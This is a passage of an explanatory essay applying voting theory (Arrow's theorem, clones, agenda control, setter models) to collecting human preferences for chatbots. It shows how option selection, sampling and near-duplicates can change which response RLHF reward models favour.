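No rule can pick an option that isn't on the ballot, so deleting the Condorcet winner keeps it from winning under any rule. In the chatbot example, all five participants prefer B to C, so if the developer leaves out A, B wins under the Borda count and every Condorcet rule. The developer could then truthfully report unanimous support for the hedged opinion over the only alternative, even though three of the five prefer a neutral answer.

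Deleting other options is less effective against a Condorcet rule. A Condorcet winner that stays on the ballot still beats everything that remains, so deleting its rivals can't make it lose. Under the strict rule that Hemaspaandra and colleagues studied, deletion can still make a losing option win by removing whatever beat it. Adding options has the opposite effect, since it can stop an option from winning but can't make a losing option win.

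Under the Borda count, deleting an option with no chance of winning can make a Condorcet winner lose. Suppose the chatbot ballot also includes E, a second neutral answer that everyone finds slightly worse than A. Three participants rank A, E, B, C and two rank B, C, A, E. A wins with 11 points to B's 9, E's 6 and C's 4. E offsets the effect of C because A's supporters rank E between A and B. If the developer deletes E as a near-duplicate, B wins the three-option ballot by 7 to 6. A Condorcet rule selects A with or without E. A developer who removes duplicates on only one side while tidying the list can therefore change a Borda result.

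When the majorities form a cycle, the developer can make any option in the cycle win by deleting others. In the earlier example with 23 voters, X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X. Deleting Z makes X win, deleting X makes Y win, and deleting Y makes Z win. This works under any rule that takes a majority vote when only two options are left, including the Borda count, instant runoff and every Condorcet rule.

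Omissions are also harder to detect than additions. Anyone who has the participants' full rankings can remove the suspected fillers, recount and see whether the winner changes. But a recount can't show whether an omitted option would have won, because the participants never ranked it.

### Why no acceptable rule avoids the problem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a condition that limits the influence of other options. As Conitzer and colleagues state it, the group's preference between A and B should depend only on how individuals rank A against B. The Borda count violates this condition even when no option is added or removed. In the chatbot example, A would win by 8 to 7 if the two B supporters ranked the options B, A, C instead of B, C, A, even though nobody would have changed their mind about A and B. A majority vote on each pair satisfies the condition, but it can produce a cycle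 instead of a ranking.

Arrow proved in 1951 that this trade-off is unavoidable when there are at least three options. Suppose a rule turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, and puts A above B whenever every voter does. If it also satisfies the independence condition, it must be a dictatorship. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that any acceptable method based on rankings has to let other options affect the comparison between A and B to some extent.

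Arrow's theorem concerns changes in how people rank the options on a fixed ballot. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, proved a related theorem about changes to the ballot itself. They studied elections in which candidates decide whether to run, and defined two conditions for a rule that picks one winner from whichever candidates enter:

- *Unanimity*: if every voter's favourite among those running is the same candidate, that candidate wins.
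- *Candidate stability*: if all the potential candidates are running, no losing candidate can change the winner by withdrawing.

With at least three potential candidates and no limits on how people may rank them, they proved that only a dictatorship satisfies both.

A cycle shows why this is true of rules that use a majority vote when only two candidates remain. Suppose A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. Whichever one the rule picks, one of the other two beats it. If the third candidate withdraws, the winner faces that rival alone and loses. The full theorem also covers rules that don't use majority votes. To prove it, Dutta and colleagues first consider elections in which all voters rank the same three candidates at the top, in any order. They show that a rule satisfying both conditions must then choose as if it followed a consistent group ranking, so, by Arrow's theorem, one voter has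 complete control. They then use candidate stability repeatedly to extend that voter's control to every other election.

Like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this result shows only that a problem exists for some set of rankings, not how often it occurs. It also covers only the removal of a single losing option from a full list. A developer can remove several options, including the one that would have won, and write new ones.

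### Clones

The easiest way to add an option is to copy one already on the ballot, and a rule might at least resist that. Options are clones if every participant ranks them next to one another, in whatever order. Nicolaus Tideman introduced this idea in 1987 and illustrated it with a childhood story, which *Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2014) retells. At 12, Tideman was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, and nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. Tideman got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11.

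Clones split their supporters' votes under plurality voting, but they can help each other under other rules. Elkind and colleagues imagine a competition in which consumers each vote for their two favourite cameras. If 60% prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak and the rest prefer Kodak to Nikon to Sony, then everyone votes for Nikon and it wins. If Sony enters two similar models, the 60% vote for both, and a Sony camera wins.

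Under the Borda count, the effect of adding clones depends on whether people agree about which clone is best. B and the fillers in the earlier pattern are clones, and adding the fillers helps B because everyone ranks B above them. Elkind and colleagues mostly assume that a manipulator can't control how voters order the clones, and they treat every order as equally likely. Suppose 60% of participants prefer A, and the developer adds a second version of B that people can't tell from the first. A gets 1.2 points per participant and each version of B gets about 0.9, so A wins easily in a large group. If everyone agrees that one version of B is better, that version gets 1.4 points and beats A. A developer who wants B to win would therefore do better to add noticeably worse copies than perfect ones.

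Tideman's condition, independence of clones, rules out both kinds of effect. Adding or removing a clone must not change whether some member of its group wins, or whether any given option outside the group wins. Conitzer and colleagues report that the Borda count "badly violates" the condition, and expect near-identical options to be common when people compare chatbot responses. Instant runoff, the single-winner version of the single transferable vote (STV), satisfies the condition, as do Schulze's rule and Split Cycle.

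Minimax does not satisfy it, even though it is a Condorcet rule. Suppose five of nine participants prefer A to B, and the developer replaces A with three differently worded versions, A1, A2 and A3. The same five prefer every version of A to B. Three of the nine rank A1 above A2 above A3, three rank A2 above A3 above A1, and three rank A3 above A1 above A2. Each version of A now loses to another version by 6 to 3, while B loses to each of them by only 5 to 4, so Minimax picks B. This manipulation requires an unlikely pattern of disagreement over wording, whereas the Borda trick requires only a worse copy.

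Ranked pairs is more complicated because victories can be the same size, and the order in which the rule accepts them can then affect who wins. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the original version isn't independent of clones. That version counts an option as a winner if it wins under at least one way of breaking such ties. A later version, which breaks ties using one fixed participant's ranking, is independent of clones but gives that participant more influence than the others.

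Independence of clones also has a gap. It protects the group of clones but doesn't determine which member wins. Berker and colleagues give an example with twelve voters:

- 3 rank A1, A2, B, C
- 2 rank A2, A1, B, C
- 4 rank B, C, A2, A1
- 3 rank C, A2, A1, B

Without A1 on the ballot, A2 wins under instant runoff. C drops out first, and its three supporters' votes go to A2, which beats B 8 to 4. If the developer adds A1, A2 has only two first places and drops out first. A1 then wins, so the winner still comes from the same group, but nine of the twelve voters prefer A2. This would matter if A1 and A2 were versions of a chatbot's answer that differed in a detail the developer cared about.

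Composition consistency closes this gap. A rule satisfies it if it gives the same result as a two-stage vote that uses the rule first to choose among groups of clones, treating each group as a single option, and then to choose within the winning group. In the example, A2 would win. Berker and colleagues prove that every composition-consistent rule is independent of clones. They also prove that instant runoff, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle are not composition-consistent. Ranked pairs is composition-consistent if one fixed participant breaks the ties.

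| Rule | Condorcet winner safe from additions it beats | Independent of clones | Composition-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | No | No | No |
| Minimax | Yes | No | No |
| Instant runoff (STV) | No | Yes | No |
| Schulze's rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs, one participant breaks ties | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Berker and colleagues also show how to make any rule that treats all options alike composition-consistent. Their procedure arranges the options in a tree of clone groups, which may contain smaller groups. It applies the original rule to the largest groups, then to the groups or options inside the winner, and so on until it reaches a single option. If the original rule treats all participants alike or always picks a Condorcet winner, so does the new one. In the chatbot example, applying the procedure to the Borda count makes A the winner.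 B and C are next to each other in all five rankings, so they form one group, which A beats by 3 to 2. Clones are defined only by the rankings, so a hedged answer and a blunt one can be clones even if they have little in common.

This method protects only against exact clones. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study near-duplicates and prove that the standard way of training a reward model isn't robust to them. A single unusual ranking can also defeat the procedure that Berker and colleagues propose. Suppose 600 participants rank A, B and then a filler, 399 rank B, the filler and then A, and one ranks B, A and then the filler. That last ranking puts A between B and the filler, so they are no longer clones. The procedure finds no groups and falls back on the ordinary Borda count, which B wins by 1,400 points to A's 1,201. A Condorcet rule still picks A,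 which beats B by 600 to 400 and the filler by 601 to 399.

### One developer instead of many candidates

Candidates can also influence an election by entering or withdrawing. *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2013) describes a Borda election with seven voters and four candidates, a, b, c and d. If all four run, c wins with 12 points and the others have 10 each. If d withdraws, a wins with 8 points to c's 7 and b's 6. Candidate d loses either way but prefers a to c, so it has a reason to withdraw.

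But each candidate controls only their own entry, which limits what they can do. Lang and colleagues call a set of entrants stable if no candidate would gain by joining or leaving. They prove that under a Condorcet rule, if there is a Condorcet winner among all the potential candidates, a set of entrants is stable exactly when it includes that winner. If the Condorcet winner isn't running, they can enter and win. Once they are running, the other candidates can't defeat them by joining or leaving, even if several act together. But a chatbot's developer can leave the Condorcet winner off the ballot, and an answer, unlike a candidate, can't enter itself.

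Candidates acting in their own interests can ensure that the Condorcet winner wins under a voting rule that wouldn't otherwise guarantee it. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties*, a 2026 paper that reviews this research, describes such a result for some voting rules when preferences are single-peaked. The Condorcet winner wins if the voters are honest and no group of candidates could all gain by changing who runs.

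Independence of clones removes one reason for candidates to withdraw. Berker and colleagues consider candidates who want the winner to be as close to them as possible, where closeness is measured by the size of the smallest group of clones containing both the candidate and the winner. They prove that under any clone-independent rule, such a candidate never does better by staying out. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Dutta and colleagues, which allows candidates to have other preferences about who wins. But Berker and colleagues' result doesn't protect against a developer who has a favourite and controls the whole list.

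Lang and colleagues also define an intermediate case, consenting control, in which an organiser can add or remove a candidate only if that candidate prefers the new winner to the old one. Human candidates might insist on such terms, but a developer doesn't need consent from a chatbot's possible answers and can generate as many as it likes at almost no cost.

In these models, whoever chooses the options knows how any given ballot would turn out, but a developer would have to estimate this, perhaps from a pilot survey. Under some rules, working out which options to add is computationally hard even with perfect information. Leaving out a popular answer takes much less knowledge, because the developer only has to know which answer it wants to avoid. Participants can't undo that omission unless they can add options themselves.

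## What the theorems say about voting on two options at a time

Burying and filler options both require a ballot with at least three options. Limiting each ballot to two options removes every reason to lie in a single vote, but participants may again have a reason to lie when the developer combines the answers to several questions. The limit also doesn't restrict which two options the developer chooses.

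### A single question

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule always gives a definite result, which may be a tie. It treats all participants alike and both options alike. If option A is winning or tied, and one participant changes their answer in A's favour, A wins outright.

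That last condition also means that voters can't gain by voting dishonestly. Someone who prefers A but votes for B can only help B, whatever the others do, so they don't need to guess how anyone else will vote.

This holds only if nothing else depends on the answer. If the developer also uses the answer to decide between other options, or to choose the next question, a participant may have a reason to give up some support for A here to gain something elsewhere.

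### Several questions with one result

In an earlier example, three participants ranked A, B, C, four ranked B, A, C, and two ranked C, A, B. A was the Condorcet winner, but B's supporters could make B win by burying A. Suppose the developer asks all nine about each pair instead of asking for rankings. A B supporter can then bury A with one false answer, claiming to prefer C to A. The effect is the same as with false rankings. Two false answers out of 27 make B win the Borda count, and four make B win under minimax.

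Each question looks like a majority vote between two options, and when the question is A against C, the liars do push the result away from the option they prefer. They accept this because C has no real chance of winning and the same answers count against A in its contest with B.

Asking about each pair separately even gives a liar a little more freedom than asking for a ranking. Suppose there are five options and a B supporter wants to keep the other options' Borda scores low. A ranking with B first and A last must give the other three options 3, 2 and 1 points. In separate answers, the participant can claim to prefer C to D, D to E and E to C, which gives each of them 2 points. The developer could reject answers that don't fit any ranking, but that would also exclude honest people, who are sometimes inconsistent.

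### Knockout votes

Many legislatures vote on two options at a time and put the winner against the next option until none are left. A developer could do the same to ask fewer questions. If everyone votes honestly and there is a Condorcet winner on the ballot, the order of the options doesn't affect the result, because the Condorcet winner wins every vote it enters.

False votes can make the result depend on the order in which pairs are compared. Suppose the nine participants first choose between A and C, and the winner then faces B. If three of B's supporters falsely vote for C, C beats A by 5 to 4, and B then beats C by 7 to 2. A would have beaten B, but the developer never asks about that pair. Under minimax, which uses votes on all three pairs, three participants voting falsely could only have produced a tie between A and B.

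The two participants who rank C first can stop this if they see it coming, but only by giving false answers themselves. They know that C would lose to B, their last choice, so they can vote for A over C in the first vote. A then survives by 5 to 4, even if all four B supporters vote for C, and goes on to beat B, as it would have if everyone had voted honestly.

When the majorities form a cycle, the order of the votes decides the result even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose three participants rank A, B, D, four rank B, D, A, and two rank D, A, B, as in the example where the developer added D to help B. The votes can be held in three orders.

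| First vote | Second vote | Winner if everyone is honest | Winner if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 5 to 4 | D beats A, 6 to 3 | D | B |
| B beats D, 7 to 2 | A beats B, 5 to 4 | A | D |
| D beats A, 6 to 3 | B beats D, 7 to 2 | B | A |

With honest votes, the option that the developer holds back until the last round always wins.

The last column assumes that participants know one another's preferences and work backwards from the final vote, a kind of voting that Robin Farquharson analysed in the 1960s. In the first order, A would lose to D in the final and B would beat D, so a first-round vote for A is in effect a vote for D. Seven of the nine participants prefer B to D, so they vote for B. The result would change even if only one of A's three supporters looked ahead and switched to B. B would then win the first vote by 5 to 4 and go on to win the final, and the person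 who switched would get their second choice instead of their last.

The developer keeps its power in this example even when participants look ahead. Each of the three options still wins under one of the orders, so a developer who wants D only has to hold back A instead of D. But the developer does need to know whether participants are looking ahead.

### How far a series of votes can lead

With more options, a series of votes can lead to a result that nobody wants. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies and three voters:

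- One ranks Z, W, X, Y
- One ranks X, Y, Z, W
- One ranks Y, Z, W, X

Suppose Z is a chatbot's current policy and the developer wants W. The developer asks three participants to choose between Z and Y, then between Y and X, and finally between X and W. If they vote honestly on each pair without thinking ahead, every change passes by 2 to 1 and the chatbot ends up with W, even though all three prefer Z to W.

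The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that this can happen very widely. Suppose a chatbot's answers can vary continuously in two ways, such as length and caution, and each participant has an ideal combination and prefers combinations closer to it. In almost all such cases, every combination can be beaten by some other. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that a series of majority votes can then lead from any combination to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that this holds for nearly all combinations under much more general preferences. It is enough that each person's preferences vary continuously and that no two people's preferences coincide, even over a small region.

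The theorem doesn't apply to a single scale with single-peaked preferences, where the median option beats all the others. It is also hard for the developer to exploit. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) points out that whoever sets the order must know everyone's preferences and may need a great many votes. Participants must also be willing to vote for a change they only barely prefer.

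Feld and colleagues calculated how hard it is to move away from the centre of opinion. In two dimensions, a median line has no more than half of the participants' ideal points on either side. If all the median lines cross at one point, that point beats every other. Usually they don't, and the radius $r$ of the smallest circle that touches them all measures how far they are from doing so. One vote can move the result at most $2r$ further from the circle's centre. Most votes move it much less, especially if each proposal has to be similar to the current policy. In an example with a radius of 1, proposals can differ from the current policy by at most 6. The next vote can then move the policy outward by no more than 0.58 from 10 units out, and by no more than 0.2 from 30 units out. Feld and colleagues expect the circle to be small in practice, especially with many voters, so a developer with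 hundreds of participants would probably struggle to exploit McKelvey's theorem fully.

### Participants who look ahead

Participants' foresight can also limit the developer. Suppose the developer announces the whole order of votes in advance, starting with Z, and the three participants reason backwards from the last vote. To get W, the developer needs an option that beats Z but loses to W, so that participants accept W to avoid something worse. No such option exists, because only Y beats Z, and Y also beats W.

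In such a case, Z *covers* W. One option covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and every option that beats it also beats the other. The political scientist Nicholas Miller suggested in 1980 that if voters look ahead, whoever sets the order can only bring about options that nothing covers, known as the uncovered set. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved a version of this in 1984, showing that an option the status quo covers can't win if the order is fixed and everyone looks ahead.

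The developer's best result is now X, which it can get by offering X first and Y second. Two of the three participants prefer Z to X, but they know that if Z wins the first vote, it will lose to Y in the second. The first vote is therefore in effect between X and Y, and X wins.

In 1985, Jeffrey Banks narrowed the possibilities further for orders that include every option on the list. An option can win under such an order only if it comes first in a chain where each option beats all the later ones and no option outside the chain beats every option in it. X followed by Y is such a chain, so X meets this condition. W doesn't, because it beats only X, and Z beats both W and X.

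These limits depend on the developer committing to an order. Ali and colleagues let it choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote, and found that this can restore all of its power. Suppose there are three rounds. With one round left, the developer will propose whichever option it likes best among those that can beat the current policy. Starting from Z, one round therefore leads to Y, two lead to X and three lead to W. In the first round, participants know that accepting Y will eventually produce W and that rejecting it will eventually produce X. Two of the three prefer W to X, so they accept Y. All three would rather have kept Z, but they cannot stop the developer from making more proposals.

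Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, this always gets the developer its favourite option if every other option has an alternative that both the developer and a majority prefer. With a finite list and no ties in anyone's preferences, one round fewer than the number of options is enough. If there is a Condorcet winner and the developer wants something else, the condition fails, because no majority prefers another option to the Condorcet winner.

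In models like McKelvey's, the condition almost always holds with three or more dimensions, even if the participants largely agree and the developer wants something very different. With one dimension, it holds only if the developer wants the same as the median participant. So a developer who wants to change how readily a chatbot gives political opinions could gain by also putting the length and tone of its answers to a vote, even if the developer is already happy with both.

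An adaptive survey, in which software picks each question based on earlier answers, seems closer to this model than to a fixed order. But the result also requires a known deadline. Ali and colleagues cite other models in which proposals can continue indefinitely and the developer has much less power. The result further requires participants who can follow the whole process and predict the developer's choices. It is hard to imagine labellers doing this when each judges a few isolated pairs.

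### One proposal against the status quo

A developer can get a result far from what most people want with a single vote, even without a cycle. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget. Voters can accept it or keep a fallback budget, but they can't propose an alternative. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want.

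Suppose a chatbot's willingness to give political opinions runs from 0 to 10. The current setting is 2, the median participant's ideal is 5, and everyone prefers settings closer to their own ideal. The developer wants 8 or more. If the developer offers 8 against 2, everyone whose ideal is above 5 votes for 8. The median participant's ideal is equally far from both, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that people who are indifferent vote yes. So 8 passes, but anything higher would fail. Without that assumption, the developer could offer 7.9 and still win.

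If the status quo $q$ is below the median ideal $M$, the highest setting that can pass is $2M-q$. With a median of 5, the developer can get 6 from a status quo of 4, and 10 from a status quo of 0. A worse status quo gives the developer more power, because people will accept a higher setting to escape it. If the status quo is at or above 5, no increase can pass.

Now suppose anyone may add an option, and someone adds 5. A majority prefers 5 to 2 and to 8, so 5 wins under any Condorcet rule. It also wins the Borda count on this three-option ballot, because nobody ranks it last and fewer than half rank either of the others first. But instant runoff would eliminate 5 first if five participants' favourite options were 2, 2, 5, 8 and 8.

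So a two-option ballot can give the developer more power than a longer one, even though every participant does best by voting honestly and the developer can truthfully report that a majority chose 8. Voting 8 down wouldn't help the median participant, who would be left with 2. In Romer and Rosenthal's words, the median voter "cannot simply 'hold out'" for a better proposal, because nobody else can make one.

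A developer with less extreme aims would use less of this power. If it wanted 7, it would offer 7. A developer that didn't know the median exactly might also offer less than 8, to avoid being left with 2.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law sets the fallback and the official can't change it. They suggested testing the model on Oregon school districts, where the fallback budget depended on a figure from 1916 that varied widely by district. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a lower fallback spend more. A chatbot's developer may have a further advantage, because it usually decides what happens if people reject the proposal. It could first launch the chatbot at 0 and then offer 10, or say that the only alternative to its proposal is removing the feature.

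Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (1990) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. For example, it assumes that voters fully understand the proposal. Lupia (1992) studied voters who know the status quo better than the proposal and are unsure what the proposer wants, but who may have credible endorsements to rely on. Participants in a survey about AI are often similarly uncertain, but they usually have no such endorsements.

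### Which pairs to ask about

With more than two options, the developer also has to decide which pairs to ask about. A ballot of $m$ options has $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 for ten options and 4,950 for a hundred, so asking about all of them soon becomes impractical. Halpern and colleagues note that the data for training language models cover only a sparse set of the possible comparisons.

A Condorcet rule doesn't always require a vote on every pair. To prove that A is the Condorcet winner, the developer only needs to compare A with each of the other $m-1$ options. If nobody knows in advance which option to test, the developer can hold a knockout, which takes $m-1$ votes. Only the option left at the end can be the Condorcet winner, since every other option has lost at least once. The developer then compares it with any options it hasn't yet faced. If all participants answer honestly and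 there are no ties, this takes at most $2m-3$ votes in total, or 17 instead of 45 for ten options. If the remaining option loses one of these extra votes, there is no Condorcet winner, and the developer may need votes on the remaining pairs to decide what to do.

Leaving out even one of the necessary pairs can hide the winner. In the chatbot example, A (neutral) narrowly beat both B (hedged) and C (blunt), and B beat C unanimously. If the developer never asks people to compare A and B, both remain unbeaten, and B looks stronger because it beat C by more than A did. This can happen even when nobody lies and all three options are on the ballot. Unlike a missing option, a missing pair is easy to spot if the developer publishes the number of answers for each pair.

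Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, construct a case in which the winner depends on one pair of options. With 100 voters, two leading options each beat all the rest by 51 to 49, with the same people voting for both. One leader beats the other by 51 to 49. The answers about every other pair don't help to choose between the leaders, and if two particular voters switched their preference between them, the winner would change.

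Shah and Yu study how to find a winner with few questions by using earlier answers to choose the next question. Each answer is one voter's next favourite option. For any Condorcet rule, they prove that the number of questions can be roughly $m$ times the minimum that someone who already knew the rankings would need to prove the result. For the Borda count, they give a method whose worst-case ratio to that minimum grows only with $\sqrt{m}$. On thousands of sets of real rankings, a simpler method typically needed only about twice the minimum for both Condorcet rules and Borda. These figures don't apply directly to pairwise questions, but there too, a close contest between two leaders can remain undecided until someone asks voters to compare the two directly.

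Adaptive questions save effort but create new ways to manipulate the vote. A participant who knows how the software works can answer in a way that prevents an unwelcome comparison, as three of B's supporters did when they knocked out A before it could face B. The developer can also stop asking when its preferred option is ahead. Shah and Yu's methods avoid that problem because they stop only when the remaining answers could not change the winner. A developer could commit to the same rule before collecting data.

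Choosing pairs at random prevents the developer from selecting them and avoids having to ask about every pair. But a random sample can still miss a decisive pair. If software makes 100 independent draws from the 45 pairs on a ten-option ballot, any particular pair has about an 11% chance of never being drawn.

| Method | What the developer can still do once the ballot is fixed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
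| All pairs | Choose the rule for combining the answers | Too many questions on a long ballot |
| Random pairs | Choose the rule, and draw again if nobody checks the draw | May miss a decisive pair or ask too few people about it |
| Pairs the developer chooses | Choose the rule, leave out awkward pairs, set the order and decide when to stop | Outsiders can't easily tell efficiency from manipulation |

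How the developer uses a random sample of pairs also affects whether participants gain by lying. If it draws one pair and adopts the majority's choice, participants do best by voting honestly, as in Gibbard's lottery. If it draws many pairs and adds up each option's wins, the result approximates a Borda count, and burying becomes useful again. The developer could rule out repeated draws by publishing the ballot first and then using a public source of random numbers to pick the pairs.

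## How reward models trained on comparisons depend on the options sampled

Developers train reward models on people's comparisons of two responses at a time. The training ranks responses by a form of Borda score rather than by majority vote, and the more often the developer samples a rival for comparison, the more it counts in that score. A developer can therefore change which response scores highest by changing how often each one is sampled, even if every labeller is honest and nobody's answers change.

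### What the training computes

If $r(y)$ is the score of response $y$ and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, the Bradley–Terry formula from earlier gives a chance of $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$ that a person prefers $y$ to $z$. If $y^+$ is the chosen response in a comparison and $y^-$ the rejected one, training looks for the scores that minimise the loss

$$L(r)=\sum \log\left(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\right)$$

over all the recorded comparisons. A comparison adds little to the loss if the chosen response already scores much higher, and a lot if it scores much lower.

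Suppose the developer has plenty of comparisons for one prompt, and the reward model can give each response any score at all. For each comparison, the developer draws two responses independently, and response $z$ comes up with probability $D(z)$. These probabilities are the sampling distribution. If $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, the Borda score of $y$ is

$$S(y)=\sum_z D(z)\,P(y\succ z)$$

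$S(y)$ is the chance that a random person prefers $y$ to a randomly drawn response, counting half a win if the drawn response is $y$ itself. If every option is equally likely to be drawn, $S$ ranks the options as the ordinary Borda count does.

The theorem is that the trained reward model gives one response a higher score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which assumes that the best-fitting scores are finite:

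1. A small increase in $r(y)$ changes the average loss in proportion to $D(y)\sum_z D(z)\,[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-P(y\succ z)]$. The bracket is the difference between how often the model predicts that $y$ will beat $z$ and how often it really does.
2. At the best-fitting scores this must be zero for every response, so $S(y)=\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$.
3. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response. A higher Borda score therefore means a higher reward, and the reverse.

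So the training matches each response's overall win rate, but it may get the result against a particular rival wrong.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed the Bradley–Terry model was correct. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues published the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF for pairs drawn uniformly at random.

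Another test used artificial data in which each option was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was its number. From 0.8 upwards, its value was either twice its number or zero, with equal chances. The average value keeps rising up to 1, but the Borda score drops at 0.8 from about 0.9 to about 0.45, because options above that point lose to every option below it half the time. The learned scores closely followed the Borda score, not the average value.

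Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show that DPO gives the same result as RLHF in this idealised setting, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the Borda count.

### Changing the winner without changing an answer

In the chatbot example, three of the five participants prefer A (neutral) to B (hedged), three prefer A to C (blunt), and all five prefer B to C. If the developer draws C with probability $q$, then

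$$S(A)-S(B)=0.1\,(1-q)-0.4\,q$$

The first term comes from A's narrow lead over B, and the second from B's better record against C. B scores higher than A exactly when $q$ is above 20%, however the developer divides the remaining draws between A and B.

In the table, A and B split the remaining draws equally. The last column gives the reward model's prediction of the percentage of people who prefer A to B. The true percentage is always 60%.

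| Share of draws that are C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Predicted share preferring A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.505 | 55% |
| 20% | 0.560 | 0.560 | 50% |
| 33% | 0.567 | 0.633 | 42% |
| 50% | 0.575 | 0.725 | 32% |

The next stage of training can turn these modest differences into large ones. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and the developer uses the stronger of the two settings described earlier, which multiplies every gap in scores by ten. The trained model then gives A about eight times as often as B if C makes up 10% of the draws, but gives B about 21 times as often as A if C makes up a third.

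The developer might cause this without intending to, because drawing the three answers equally often looks fair but puts C's share well above 20%. When A and B are equally common, A wins only if more than half of the questions compare A directly with B.

Gölz and colleagues note that drawing an option more often has the same effect as adding copies of it. Adding copies of A and B reduces C's share. If one response in six is C and the other five are A, B and perfect copies of them, C's share is 17% and A wins, even if four of the five are B or its copies. Perfect copies of B can therefore help A, unlike the worse copies that act as fillers.

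In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same pattern of preferences in an example about colours. They assume that the trained model almost always gives the highest-scoring answer, which requires a very weak penalty for departing from the starting model. They don't think a stronger penalty solves the problem, because the result would then fall somewhere between the Borda winner and the behaviour of the unaligned starting model.

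As with fillers, outsiders with the data could detect this kind of influence, here by changing the weight of the comparisons with C and refitting the scores.

The developer has even more control if it chooses which pairs of responses to compare instead of drawing the two responses independently. Gölz and colleagues point out that the Borda score is then no longer defined, and they see no obvious way to extend the theorem. In the chatbot example, leaving out comparisons of A with B favours B, while leaving out comparisons of B with C favours A.

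If majority preferences form a cycle, the developer can make any option in it win by choosing which pairs labellers compare. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives an example with three groups of labellers. With groups of equal size, two-thirds of people prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. If the developer never asks labellers to compare X with Z, the best-fitting scores put X first and Z last, and they predict that 80% of people prefer X to Z, when only 33% do. Leaving out X against Y instead puts Y first, and leaving out Y against Z puts Z first, so the developer can make any of the three win by omitting the comparison it would lose.

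### Near-duplicate responses

Duplicates can appear without deliberate copying. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's answers to a given prompt tend to fall into a few kinds, so repeated sampling produces many versions of the same answer with different wording, order or length. The number of versions depends on the model and on how the developer filters its output, and is weak evidence of what people want. Exact copies are easy to merge, but near-duplicates are harder to identify.

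Procaccia and colleagues say a training method handles near-duplicate responses well if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and leaves every other score nearly unchanged. They use an example to show that standard reward learning fails this test. In the example, 40% of labellers rank X, Y, Z, 30% rank Z, X, Y, and 30% rank Y, Z, X. Labellers sometimes make mistakes, choosing the option they prefer about 91% of the time when it is one place higher in their ranking and 99% of the time when it is two places higher.

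Suppose X beats Y in 64% of comparisons, Y beats Z in 64%, and Z beats X in 55%. Adding up each option's win rates, with half a win against itself, gives X 1.59, Y 1.50 and Z 1.41. If the developer adds an exact copy of Z, Y gains 0.64 and X gains only 0.45, which puts Y ahead by 2.14 to 2.04. The reward model now ranks Y first instead of X, even though the copy gives labellers nothing new to judge.

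Their remedy is to give less weight to responses that have close neighbours. It requires an embedding, which represents each response as a point in space so that similar texts are close together. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of the whole space that is closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{y\neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

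where the last term stops the scores from growing without limit. In one illustration, three responses occupy three corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth response then appears very close to one of the two heavier ones. That response's weight falls to 0.025 and the newcomer gets 0.395, so together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method passes their test, provided that each labeller values nearby responses similarly.

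Procaccia and colleagues also tested the weighted loss on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of labeller, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions that focused on romance scored highest on the original data, but those about art scored highest once the data included near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, the average scores for the three topics hardly changed. The researchers designed this case to show the problem and say that it does not show how common the problem is. Their theorem also requires many comparisons of every pair, whereas in practice labellers may see each generated response only once. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses first.

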